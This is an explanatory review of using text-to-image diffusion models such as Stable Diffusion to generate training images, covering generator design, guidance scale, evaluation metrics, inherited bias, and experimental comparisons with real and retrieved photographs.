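# Training Images Made by Text-to-Image Diffusion Models: Usefulness, Representation Gaps and Inherited Bias

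## How a text-to-image model produces a training set

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image are among the best known. Computer-vision researchers use these models to make training data. Someone who needs a thousand labelled pictures of beetles can enter "a photo of a beetle", generate a thousand images and train a classifier on them. The text-to-image model is the generator, the captioned images it learned from are the upstream data, and the classifier, captioner, detector or recognition system that learns from its output is the downstream model.

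*Is synthetic data from generative models ready for image recognition?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual reasons for wanting generated training data: collecting and labelling images by hand is slow and expensive, and privacy and usage rights limit what anyone may collect. In some fields the images are especially expensive to capture, and *Diversity is Definitely Needed* (Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues, 2023) gives satellite images as an example. A generator can also produce rare cases on request, such as a road in thick fog or an unusual crop disease, which a photographer might wait years to capture. Researchers disagree about whether generated images train a downstream model as well as real ones do, whether they pass on or repair the generator's gaps and stereotypes, and whether they protect the people who appear in the generator's training data.

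### Inside the generator

Many current generators follow the latent diffusion design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. The design has an image autoencoder, a text encoder and a denoising network.

Developers train the autoencoder first. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that grid. At a compression factor of 8 per side, a 512-by-512-pixel image becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions with a few numbers at each. This saves computation, since most of the bits in a digital image record details that nobody notices. Rombach and colleagues found that factors between 4 and 16 worked well. Training was slow at lower factors, and a factor of 32 lost too much information.

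The denoising network then learns from captioned images in latent form. For each image the training program picks a random noise level *t*, mixes that much random noise ε into the latent to give *z*<sub>t</sub>, and has the network estimate the noise from the noisy latent and the caption. Training reduces the average squared error of that estimate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

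Here *y* is the caption, τ is the text encoder and ε<sub>θ</sub> is the denoising network. The text encoder turns the caption into a sequence of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. In the denoising network, cross-attention compares each region of the image with each of these vectors and blends in the ones that match best, so the word "red" can affect the car without affecting the road. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes its text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. According to Shipard and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on 2.3 billion image-caption pairs from LAION-5B, a collection gathered from the web.

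Generation runs the process backwards, starting from a latent grid that the program fills with pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the grid, the program removes part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, typically tens of times. The decoder then converts the finished latent into pixels in one pass. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so one prompt with a thousand seeds gives a thousand different pictures. Reusing a seed can also make pictures from different prompts look alike. When Shipard and colleagues used one seed across prompts for a photo, a drawing and a painting of a car, the cars shared features such as shape, position and colour.

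Newer generators keep the same overall design but change some details. Many use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the latent from noise toward an image, instead of predicting the noise (*DiTailed*, 2026). The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three-part division, with a vision-language model as the text encoder because its representations of words and images are already aligned. Its successor, the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), keeps the division and raises the compression factor to 16. The developers also filter out images that score low for visual appeal, fine-tune on a smaller set chosen for quality, and finally reward the model for output that scores well on aesthetics and portrait quality. Because of this selection, the output of such a generator is not a representative sample of what ordinary cameras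 record, which may matter a good deal when it is used as training data.

The autoencoder alone makes images less useful for training, so part of the difference between generated and real images doesn't depend on the prompt. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) passed real photographs through several autoencoders and back, with no generation in between, and trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the rebuilt copies. Accuracy on untouched real photographs was 73.0% after training on the originals and 70.5% after training on copies from Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder. When the images were filtered to keep only fine detail, accuracy was 51.6% with the originals and 37.6% with the copies. The newer FLUX autoencoder did about the same, at 70.6% and 37.7%.

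### The guidance scale

Left to itself, a denoising network often produces images that match the prompt loosely or look poor. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* and which *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) calls a standard for controlling generation. During training, developers blank out the caption at random, for perhaps one image in ten, so that the same network also learns to denoise without one. At each step of generation the network then runs twice, once with the prompt *c* and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the program exaggerates the difference:

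$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

The number *s* is the guidance scale. If the network estimates 0.2 for some entry without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 3 gives 0.5. At *s* = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary prompted estimate, and larger values push harder towards the prompt. (Ho and Salimans write *w* for *s* − 1, so their zero means no guidance.)

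Stronger guidance makes the images less varied. In Ho and Salimans's tests on small ImageNet images, raising *s* from 1 to 5 lifted the Inception Score, which rewards pictures that a classifier recognises with confidence, from about 54 to 260. The Fréchet distance from real images, where lower is better, was best at *s* = 1.1, at 1.55, and worsened to 26.2 by *s* = 5. In tests by Rombach and colleagues, even a mild scale of 1.5 raised precision, the share of generated images that fall near real ones, from 0.71 to 0.87, but lowered recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, from 0.62 to 0.48. That loss is acceptable to an illustrator who needs one good picture, but it is a problem for a training set, which needs the range.

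Short prompts may worsen this loss of diversity. In *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency*, Zhang, Courville and colleagues (2026) trained a small diffusion model on four clusters of points labelled white dog, black dog, white cat and black cat, then prompted it with "cat" alone. Without guidance, the output stayed fairly close to the two cat clusters. At a guidance scale of 3, it collected in the nearly empty region between them, and its statistical divergence from the true distribution rose from 1.20 to 23.78. This is a two-dimensional toy experiment, so it supports only an intuition, but a bare class name is the same kind of general prompt. Ho and Salimans warned that lost diversity could do harm where part of the data is under-represented. Strong guidance can also change each group's share of the output.

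### One dataset from start to finish

The experiment by Shipard and colleagues shows the whole procedure at a small scale. They made synthetic replacements for the training images of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten everyday classes such as cat, truck and airplane. They put each class name into the template "an image of a {class}" and used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 40 denoising steps, to generate as many images per class as the real dataset holds. They then shrank the images from 512 by 512 pixels to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32. They labeled each image with the class in its prompt, so nobody had to annotate the images by hand. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on these images alone classified 60.5% of images correctly when tested on real CIFAR-10 photographs.

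The next experiments aimed to make the images more varied. Prompts for drawings, posters, sketches and other styles raised accuracy to 68.0%, although roughly nine in ten of those images were not realistic. Choosing the guidance scale at random between 1 and 5 raised accuracy to 72.9%. Pooling all the variants gave 81%, but the pooled set was also several times larger, so this figure reflects both variety and quantity. The random-guidance result is clearer evidence that variety helps.

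Using prompts as labels avoids separate annotation, but the labels are wrong when the images don't show the intended class. When CIFAR-100 class names were used as bare prompts, "apple" produced the company's logo as well as the fruit, "beetle" produced Volkswagens, and "ray" produced sunbeams, stingrays and men. The images of unintended subjects enter the training set with wrong labels. Object detection also requires boxes marking where objects are, which a prompt does not specify. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a separate segmentation model, SAM3, to draw them.

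Many pipelines therefore add a filter. Using an earlier generator called GLIDE, He et al. had a language model expand each class name into sentences such as "a white airplane hovering over a beach and a city". They then scored every image with CLIP and discarded those it could not confidently assign to the intended class. Using sentences instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 6.7 percentage points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images sorted by land use, but lowered it by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, probably because some sentences brought in other objects. Filtering, which can remove such images, consistently improved results. However, this kind of filter favours images that CLIP already classifies easily and may throw out correct but unusual ones.

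The method had changed little by 2026. Adamkiewicz and colleagues generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, with a guidance scale of 2.0 and 50 steps for most models. They compared class-name prompts with detailed captions that a language model had written from real photographs. Such captions give a generator its best chance of producing good training images, but they require the real images that the synthetic set is meant to replace.

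### Four uses

Shipard and colleagues trained only on synthetic data, which is the strictest test of what generated images contain. Even this approach depends indirectly on real photographs, because the generator learned from them.

Researchers can also add synthetic images to a set of real ones. With 16 real EuroSAT images per class, He and colleagues reached 88.5% accuracy by training on both kinds together, about one percentage point more than by training on one kind after the other. The synthetic images helped less as the number of real ones grew.

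In synthetic pretraining, a model trains on generated images first and is then fine-tuned on real ones. It only needs to learn general visual features from the generated images, and fine-tuning can correct some of the errors it picks up from them. On CIFAR-100, He and colleagues measured 78.8% accuracy without pretraining, 83.9% after pretraining on 1.2 million generated images, and 84.5% after pretraining on ImageNet, which has about as many real images.

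Editing starts from a real photograph instead of pure noise. The program adds some noise to the photograph, then denoises it under a prompt, so the result keeps part of the original. Adding only a little noise produces a near copy, and adding more lets the generator change more of the image. In the same EuroSAT setting, He and colleagues gained 1.4 points by starting from noised real images.

Generated images can be a useful supplement to real data even if they fail as the only training data, so the claim that "synthetic data works" means little until we know which use it refers to.

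### Measures

Synthetic-to-real accuracy is the accuracy, on real test images, of a model trained only on generated ones. It needs a baseline, usually the same architecture trained on an equal number of real images. The reverse test, in which a classifier trained on real images labels generated ones, measures only whether the individual images are recognisable, so a thousand near-identical pictures of golden retrievers would still score high.

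Other measures compare the two sets of images directly. Each begins by passing every image through a trained network that turns it into a list of numbers, its features, so that similar pictures lie close together. The Fréchet distance, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) brought to image generation in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, summarises each set by the mean *m* and covariance *C* of its features:

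$$d^2 = \lVert m_{r} - m_{g} \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_{r} + C_{g} - 2\,(C_{r} C_{g})^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and a lower score is better. Heusel and colleagues took their features from a classifier called Inception, which is why the score is commonly called Fréchet Inception Distance. Zhang and colleagues use a newer network, DINOv2, so their scores aren't comparable with Inception-based ones. With a single feature, the formula becomes the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Lost variety and a shift in the mean can therefore produce the same score. A generated set with the right mean but a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2 scores 1, and so does a set with the right standard deviation but a mean that is off by 1.

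Density and coverage do separate them. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, draw a ball around each real image *X*<sub>i</sub>, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest real neighbour. With *N* real images and *M* generated images *Y*<sub>j</sub>,

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[Y_j \in B_i\right] \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{some } Y_j \in B_i\right]$$

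where *B*<sub>i</sub> is the ball around *X*<sub>i</sub> and **1**[ ] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Density counts how many balls the average generated image falls into, divided by *k*. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image close by.

For example, four real dog photographs might lie along one feature, with two studio portraits at 0 and 1 and two shots of dogs in snow at 5 and 6. With *k* = 1, the ball around each photograph has radius 1.

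| Generated images at | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 (both studio) | 4/2 = 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| 0.4 and 5.5 (one of each) | 4/2 = 2 | 4/4 = 1 |
| 0.4 and 3 (one resembles no real photograph) | 2/2 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

Density can exceed 1, as it does here, when generated images cluster where real images are close together. High density with low coverage indicates a narrow set, while low values of both suggest that the generated images are unlike real ones. Later work has found that coverage is lower for many newer generators.

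Density and coverage both have weaknesses. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports that density is unstable with samples of 10,000 or fewer, and describes a constructed case in which coverage stayed at 1 while the variety of the generated set changed greatly. Coverage over a whole dataset can also hide the loss of a small group. If 2% of the real images show wheelchair users and the generator produces nothing like those images, coverage may fall by only 0.02.

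The subgroup gap is the difference in a downstream model's performance between groups of people or kinds of image. A classifier that is right for 92% of one group and 84% of another has a gap of 8 percentage points. Each group's own figure matters as much as the gap, because the gap also shrinks when results worsen for the better-served group. Small test groups make the gap unreliable. With 100 test images, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points.

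### Three faults under one name

Rombach and colleagues cautioned in 2021 that deep learning tends to reproduce or worsen biases already present in its data, and left open how far their own design does so. The question has since been hard to answer partly because "bias" can refer to separate faults. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of an engineer". If only 50 show women, the set has too few images of a group, which a simple count will reveal. If 500 show women but nearly all are about thirty years old, in the same white helmet and the same soft light, the group has too little variety. A count would miss this, and detecting it requires a measure such as coverage, computed for that group alone. If the women are numerous and varied but always sit at desks while the men stand on building sites, the set contains a stereotyped association, which can be found by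 checking which attributes occur together.

A training set has a representation gap when it contains too few images of a group or when its images of that group all look alike. The term also covers groups, places or conditions that the generator depicts inaccurately. Generating more images of the same kind would fix a shortage, but it would not add variety where a group's images all look alike, and it would reinforce a stereotype by giving the downstream model more examples of it.

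## The case that generated images can replace or extend scarce real data

Supporters of generated training data argue that useful real images are hard to collect at scale. Scraping uncurated photographs from the web is cheap, but once a collection is very large, adding more does little for models that learn without labels. Curated collections are more useful per image but expensive, and small ones suit only a narrow range of tasks. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data*, proposed generating the images with a text-to-image model instead. Whoever writes the prompts decides what the dataset contains, and computing cost is the only limit on the number of images.

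The generator has also learned from far more pictures than most laboratories could label. *Fake it till you make it* (Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues, 2022) compares training on generated images to distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger, already trained one.

The evidence that generated images can extend a small set of real ones is much better than the evidence that they can replace real images. Some of the highest scores come from generators that researchers had first trained on the dataset they wanted to replace, an approach that is little help to someone who has no such dataset.

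### When extra samples can help

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Fake*, explain the value of extra images with a standard bound from learning theory. Suppose the training images come from the same distribution as the test images. Then, with probability of at least 1 − δ, every classifier that training could produce satisfies

$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal{F}| + \log(1/\delta)}{|S|}}$$

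where |*S*| is the number of training images and |*F*| is the number of classifiers to choose from. Ten times as many images shrink the bound by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. However, the guarantee depends on the two distributions being the same. If a generator always centres the object and lights it softly, a million more samples will describe centred, softly lit objects very precisely and won't correct the difference from ordinary photographs. For a network the size of ResNet-50 the bound is too loose to predict accuracy, but it gives a reasonable expectation: more generated images should help at first, and the gains should level off at a point that depends on the mismatch.

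Generated images can also offset accidental patterns in a small dataset. If all twelve photographs of a kingfisher show it perched on a branch and facing left, a classifier may come to rely on the branch. Adding generated images of kingfishers in flight weakens that shortcut. Ordinary augmentation adds some variation by flipping, cropping and recolouring photographs, and a method called Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, but neither can show the bird from behind. A generator can supply this kind of variation with little effort.

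Generated images may also help balance classes. A classifier trained on 1,000 images of one condition and 20 of another can score well overall while almost never predicting the rare one, a known problem with chest X-rays. Generating more images of the rare condition makes it appear more often in training. Repeating the 20 real images would do the same, so generated images are worth making only if they add accurate variation.

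A generator trained on only 20 images can do little more than recombine them. An off-the-shelf generator adds variation it learned from its own training data, although the relevant photographs in that data might be more useful than images generated from them.

### Early results with off-the-shelf generators

In 2022, He and colleagues tested the hardest case, with no real training images of the target classes. They started with CLIP, which can already classify a picture by comparing it with class names, and trained only its final classifying layer on images generated by GLIDE. Across 17 datasets, average accuracy rose from 55.1% to 59.5% for a CLIP model built on ResNet-50, and from 65.4% to 68.3% for a stronger one built on a newer type of network, the vision transformer (ViT).

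The gains varied widely between datasets. With the ResNet-50 version, accuracy on the EuroSAT satellite images rose from 37.5% to 55.4%, but ImageNet gained less than half a point and a dataset of food photographs gained almost nothing. He and colleagues attributed the differences mainly to GLIDE's own training data, which resembled some of the datasets more than others. They also found it best to keep the encoder fixed. When they trained most of the network on generated images, EuroSAT accuracy fell to 52.1%.

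CLIP had already been trained on a huge collection of real images, so these gains do not show how well a model can learn from generated images alone. To test this, He and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 50,000 generated images of the CIFAR-100 classes. It reached 28.7% accuracy on real test images, about the same as training on 9,500 real images. Matching one real image therefore took roughly five generated ones, and generating more did not improve accuracy further.

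Sariyildiz and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to try to copy ImageNet, the best-known benchmark in image classification. ImageNet's main version has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, but they did most of their experiments on a subset of 100 classes with 126,689 photographs. They gave the model only the class names, adding short definitions from the dictionary database WordNet in some versions. The definitions resolved some ambiguous names, such as "papillon", which is a breed of dog in ImageNet.

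A ResNet-50 trained on generated images reached 64.8% accuracy on the 100-class test, compared with 87.4% for one trained on the same number of photographs. On all 1,000 classes, training on generated images gave 42.9%, while training on photographs gave 76.1% to 80.1%, depending on the training recipe. The guidance scale affected accuracy more than the wording of the prompt did. Lowering the scale from the default of 7.5 to 2 raised 100-class accuracy from 43.1% to 63.5% when the prompts were just class names.

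Sariyildiz and colleagues then generated more images for the 100 classes. Accuracy rose to 72.4% with ten times as many images, but only to 73.3% with fifty times as many, or more than six million. This levelling-off is expected when generated images differ from the test photographs. Accuracy was still 14 points below that achieved with a much smaller real dataset, so the generators of 2022 were far from a full replacement for labelled photographs.

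### Stronger results in pretraining

Generated images did much better when networks had less to learn from them. In a test called a linear probe, researchers train a network on generated images, freeze it, and then fit a single new classifying layer on labelled real images. As in synthetic pretraining, the network only has to learn general features from the generated images.

The network that Sariyildiz and colleagues trained on their synthetic ImageNet averaged 68.4% accuracy on linear probes over ten other datasets. Two networks trained on the real ImageNet averaged 65.7% and 66.5%. Training on the synthetic images therefore produced features that were, on average, at least as useful as those from 1.3 million photographs, even though it gave only 42.9% accuracy on the ImageNet classes themselves. The networks trained on real images were still clearly better at identifying pet breeds, at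 92% to 93% against 88.7%.

He and colleagues had similar results when they fine-tuned the whole network. When they increased the number of generated images used for pretraining from 1.2 million to 3.6 million, CIFAR-100 accuracy rose to 85.2%, slightly above the result of pretraining on ImageNet. That comparison favoured the generated images, because there were three times as many of them and the prompts used CIFAR-100's own class names. They also ran a more even test on object detection, with ImageNet class names and 1.2 million images of each kind. The detection score was 66.1 without pretraining, and supervised pretraining raised it to 79.0 with generated images and 81.3 with real ones.

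Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *StableRep*, designed a training method around something that generators do easily and photographers do not, which is to produce many different pictures of the same description. Their method is a form of contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to pictures that belong together and different features to the rest. SimCLR, an earlier contrastive method, makes its matching pictures by cropping one photograph in two ways. StableRep instead generates several pictures from one caption and treats them all as matches. For a picture with features *a* and a batch of other pictures with features *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>K</sub>, the loss is

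$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log q_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(a \cdot b_i / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(a \cdot b_j / T)}$$

*q*<sub>i</sub> is the network's estimate of the probability that picture *i* shares the caption, and *T* is a constant that sets how heavily the estimate weights the closest features. If *m* pictures in the batch share the caption, *p*<sub>i</sub> is 1/*m* for each of them and 0 for the others. If the caption describes a dog riding a bicycle, the dogs, bicycles and backgrounds will differ from picture to picture, so the network can reduce the loss only by detecting what the pictures have in common.

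Tian and colleagues took 8.3 million captions from CC12M, a collection of images and captions from the web, and generated ten pictures for each with Stable Diffusion 1.5. These are the linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet for networks of the same size:

| Training method | Real CC12M images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| CLIP | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| StableRep | not applicable | 73.5% |

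StableRep trained on generated images beat CLIP trained on photographs by 3.2 points. But CLIP did worse when trained on generated images instead of photographs, so the advantage comes from combining generated images with a method that uses several images per caption. StableRep also had about 83 million distinct images, compared with roughly 10 million photographs for CLIP, although both received the same amount of training. A supporter would answer that a generator is useful precisely because nobody could collect ten photographs for each of eight million captions.

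In a smaller SimCLR experiment, Tian and colleagues got their best results at a guidance scale of about 8, far above the 2 that worked best for Sariyildiz and colleagues. This is probably because millions of different captions already provide variety, while images prompted with a class name get most of their variety from the sampling. A scale that works for one kind of dataset may therefore work poorly for another.

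Later in 2023, the method SynCLR also did without real captions. Tian and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 write about 150 million captions from a list of concepts, and generated four images for each, 600 million in all. They used GPT-4 to suggest plausible settings for the concepts, because random combinations, such as a blue whale on a football field, gave worse results. ImageNet linear-probe accuracy was 80.7% with a medium-sized vision transformer and 83.0% with a larger one, about the same as CLIP. On the ADE20k benchmark for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, SynCLR's features beat those of MAE, a method that learns by filling in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs. The gain was 6.2 points with the medium-sized model and 4.1 with the larger one.

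This is probably the best early evidence that models can learn general features from generated images. But the concept list included the class names of ImageNet and several other test datasets, and the sampling favoured some of them, so the training images were partly tailored to the tests. Anyone who knows what a model will be used for can choose the subjects of its training images in the same way, which is a real advantage of generated data. The result is weaker evidence, though, for tasks that nobody had in mind when the captions were written.

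### Generators fitted to the target's own images

Classifiers trained only on generated images become much more accurate when researchers first train the generator on the dataset they want to copy. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, fine-tuned Google's Imagen on the ImageNet training photographs. Before fine-tuning, images generated from short class names trained a very poor classifier. Afterwards, the Fréchet distance from real ImageNet images was 1.76, a record low at the time. A ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million of the new images reached 64.96% accuracy. This rose to 69.24% when Imagen produced the images at 1,024 pixels per side instead of 256, even though the classifier received all images at the same size. The same network reached 73.09% when trained on the photographs, and 76.39% with a longer training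 recipe.

Azizi and colleagues focused on adding generated images to real ones. With 1.2 million of each, ResNet-50 accuracy rose from 76.39% to 78.17%, and all twelve combinations of network and input size they tried improved by 0.3 to 1.8 points. As they added more high-resolution generated images, accuracy fell back to the real-only level once the combined set reached 6 million images. At 12 million it was 73.70%, almost 3 points below the accuracy from training on the photographs alone. By then nine in ten images were generated, so the classifier was mostly learning the generator's version of ImageNet. With 64×64-pixel images, accuracy kept rising up to 12 million images, perhaps because small photographs hold less information and leave more for generated ones to add.

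The Real-Fake method made more use of the real images. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the target dataset, used captions of its photographs as prompts, and started generation from the photographs themselves. On ImageNet, classifiers trained on generated images reached 70.9% accuracy with as many images as the real dataset and 76.0% with ten times as many, compared with 79.6% for classifiers trained on real data. On the 100-class version, generated images gave higher accuracy than the real ones once there were about 6.5 times as many.

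In their tests of the separate parts on 100 classes, accuracy was 66.0% with none of the improvements, 73.3% with fine-tuning alone, and 76.3% when the original generator started from real photographs. The largest single gain therefore came from editing photographs the experimenters already had. This is good evidence that generated images can augment real data, but much weaker evidence that they can replace it.

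In *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation* (May 2026), Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen trained a latent diffusion model on the 130,000 photographs of a 100-class ImageNet subset. Instead of text, the model takes features that a pretrained network, such as DINOv2, extracts from a real photograph, and it generates new pictures with similar content from fresh noise. A classifier trained on an equal number of generated images reached 69.4% accuracy, below the 77.26% from real data. With three times as many generated images, accuracy passed that of the real data, and with four times as many it reached 79.26%. Images from a generator that received only class labels never got beyond 68.5%, so the richer description of each picture mattered.

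However, the baseline was modest. When Karthikeyan and colleagues trained on the same photographs with Mixup, accuracy was 81.58%, higher than with any of their purely synthetic sets. The best result, 82.22%, came from combining the photographs with twice as many generated images. DINOv2 had also been trained on a large collection of other real images, so the generator drew on more real data than the 130,000 photographs.

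The table compares ResNet-50 classifiers trained only on generated images with classifiers trained only on real ones. The real-image baselines differ partly because their training recipes differ.

| Experiment | Generator trained on the target's photographs? | Classes | Generated, equal number | Generated, larger set | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sariyildiz and colleagues | No | 100 | 64.8% | 73.3% (50×) | 87.4% |
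| Sariyildiz and colleagues | No | 1,000 | 42.9% | – | 76.1–80.1% |
| Azizi and colleagues | Yes | 1,000 | 69.2% | – | 73.1% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Yes | 1,000 | 70.9% | 76.0% (10×) | 79.6% |
| Karthikeyan and colleagues | Yes | 100 | 69.4% | 79.3% (4×) | 77.3% |

Generated images did not match an equal number of real ones in any of these experiments. Two methods eventually outperformed real data on small versions of ImageNet, but both needed several times as many images and a generator trained on the real photographs.

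### Filling particular gaps

Recent supporters aim more narrowly to generate images for skills that models learn poorly from ordinary datasets. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often make mistakes about depth, viewpoint and the positions of objects. In *VisionFoundry*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that needs only the name of such a skill as input. A language model writes a question, its answer and a detailed prompt, an image generator produces the picture, and another model checks that the picture agrees with the answer. In an audit of 140 attempts, the generator got the picture wrong 31 times. The checker caught all but one of these errors, but it also rejected ten good pictures.

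Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from this pipeline, covering ten skills, improved each of three existing models on all five measures of visual perception. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, improved from 66.0% to 76.5% on a test of three-dimensional relations and from 35.3% to 42.0% on a test built from confusingly similar pairs of images. Its results on general benchmarks were mixed, with small losses on some.

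Such gains might come from the questions rather than the images, so Zhou and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They took 1,000 natural images and used one model to caption them and another to write questions and answers from the captions. For the synthetic version, they kept every question and answer but replaced each natural image with one generated from its caption. The smallest model scored 0.3 to 2.6 points higher with the synthetic images on all five reported benchmarks.

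This is rare direct evidence of generated images beating natural ones under the same supervision, but the design may favour the generated images. Both they and the questions came from the captions. If a caption misdescribed a photograph, the answer would be wrong for the photograph but could still be right for the generated image. The advantage may therefore come from a closer match between image and text, which would still be useful to someone building a dataset but would not mean that the generated images are better in themselves.

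Another possibility is that the trained model simply inherits the abilities of the stronger models in the pipeline. To test this, Zhou and colleagues used the open model Qwen-Image as the generator and had the 3-billion-parameter model check its own training pictures. Fine-tuning on 10,000 of these examples still raised its score on three-dimensional relations from 66.0% to 75.2%, so a powerful checker was evidently not the main source of the gain.

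Industrial inspection is a more typical case of scarcity, since engineers may need months to collect and label enough images of a defect. In *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data*, Trabucco, Wani and colleagues (2025) took between 32 and 512 real images from each of four object-detection datasets, including one of manufacturing defects. They generated ten images for every real one with SDXL, a later model in the Stable Diffusion family, using prompts written by a vision-language model from real images. In some runs they also gave SDXL a layout, traced from the edges in a real photograph, to control where objects appeared. Another model drew the bounding boxes, and they trained a small detector on an equal mix of real and generated images.

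When the prompts and layouts came only from the small real set, prompts alone usually worked better than prompts with layouts. Reusing a few layouts keeps the generated images close to the originals. When both came from a larger pool of real photographs, layouts helped much more. Detection scores were then 34% higher on average than with the small real set alone, and up to 177% higher.

The detector in the real-only comparison never trained on that larger pool, and an engineer with 32 photographs would have no such pool to copy layouts from. Trabucco and colleagues used it to estimate how much a good source of new layouts would help, and noted that effective methods for generating them did not yet exist. The result that applies to the engineer is less dramatic, but generated images did improve the detector beyond ordinary augmentation in almost all settings, including those that drew only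 on the few real images available.

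## The case that real images from the generator's own training data serve better

Most of the experiments described so far compared generated images with a benchmark's own photographs, or with large real collections that nobody had chosen for the task. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compared them with relevant real images from the generator's own training data. The generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images. Someone who needs pictures of a particular airliner can prompt the generator for them or search LAION-2B for photographs of it. Training on the photographs found this way, called the retrieval baseline, matched or beat training on generated images in every comparison that Geng and colleagues ran with equal numbers of images.

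### The data processing inequality

The argument starts from a theorem of information theory. Let *X* be the facts that a classifier has to learn, *D* the upstream data, *G* the trained generator and *S* the images it produces. Suppose that *G* depends on *X* only through *D*, and *S* only through *G*. Then

$$I(X;S) \;\le\; I(X;G) \;\le\; I(X;D)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can lose information about *X* but cannot add any.

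For example, suppose the only question is whether an airliner has two engines or four, with both equally likely beforehand. Upstream photographs that settle the question carry one bit of information about it. If the generator draws the right number 90% of the time, a single generated picture carries about 0.53 bits. More pictures may bring the total closer to one bit, but never above it. Changing the random seed doesn't raise this limit because, as *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains, randomness adds information about a quantity only if it is correlated with that quantity.

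This makes some earlier results look odd. SynCLR, which trained only on Stable Diffusion's output, could outperform a CLIP model trained on all of LAION-2B, Stable Diffusion's own training data. Geng and colleagues argue that the comparison changed two things at once. SynCLR's images were generated, but its developers had also aimed them at the test tasks, while LAION-2B is a general collection.

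| | General collection | Chosen for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | CLIP trained on LAION-2B | Retrieval baseline |
| Generated images | Images from general captions | SynCLR |

SynCLR and CLIP differ both in whether their images are generated and in how those images were chosen, so the gain could come from either. Comparing data like SynCLR's with retrieved photographs changes only whether the images are generated.

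### The retrieval experiment

Geng and colleagues used five benchmarks on which generated images had looked promising: ImageNet, Describable Textures (DTD), FGVC-Aircraft, Stanford Cars and Oxford Flowers102. They used the language model Llama 2 to turn class names into captions, some with an added background or spatial relation. They then generated images from these captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a guidance scale of 2.

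Geng and colleagues retrieved real images in two ways. The simpler one takes every LAION-2B image whose caption contains a class name. This works for "fire lily" but poorly for a name like "lined texture", which people seldom write in captions. The other uses CLIP to find the images and captions closest in meaning to a query. They chose between the two by validation accuracy, and used name matching for aircraft and flowers and the CLIP search for the rest. They removed retrieved images that duplicated test images. They then used CLIP to score every image, generated or retrieved, against its label, and kept the top 30% in each class.

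The downstream model was a CLIP ViT-B/16 image encoder, already trained on LAION-2B, which the researchers fine-tuned on either generated or real images. They measured its performance with a linear probe and by zero-shot accuracy, which here means testing the fine-tuned model without training it on the benchmark's own photographs. Each result is the average of at least three runs.

Generated images helped most on FGVC-Aircraft, where the task is to tell aircraft models apart:

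| Images used for fine-tuning | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7% |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7% |
| 500,000 generated | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

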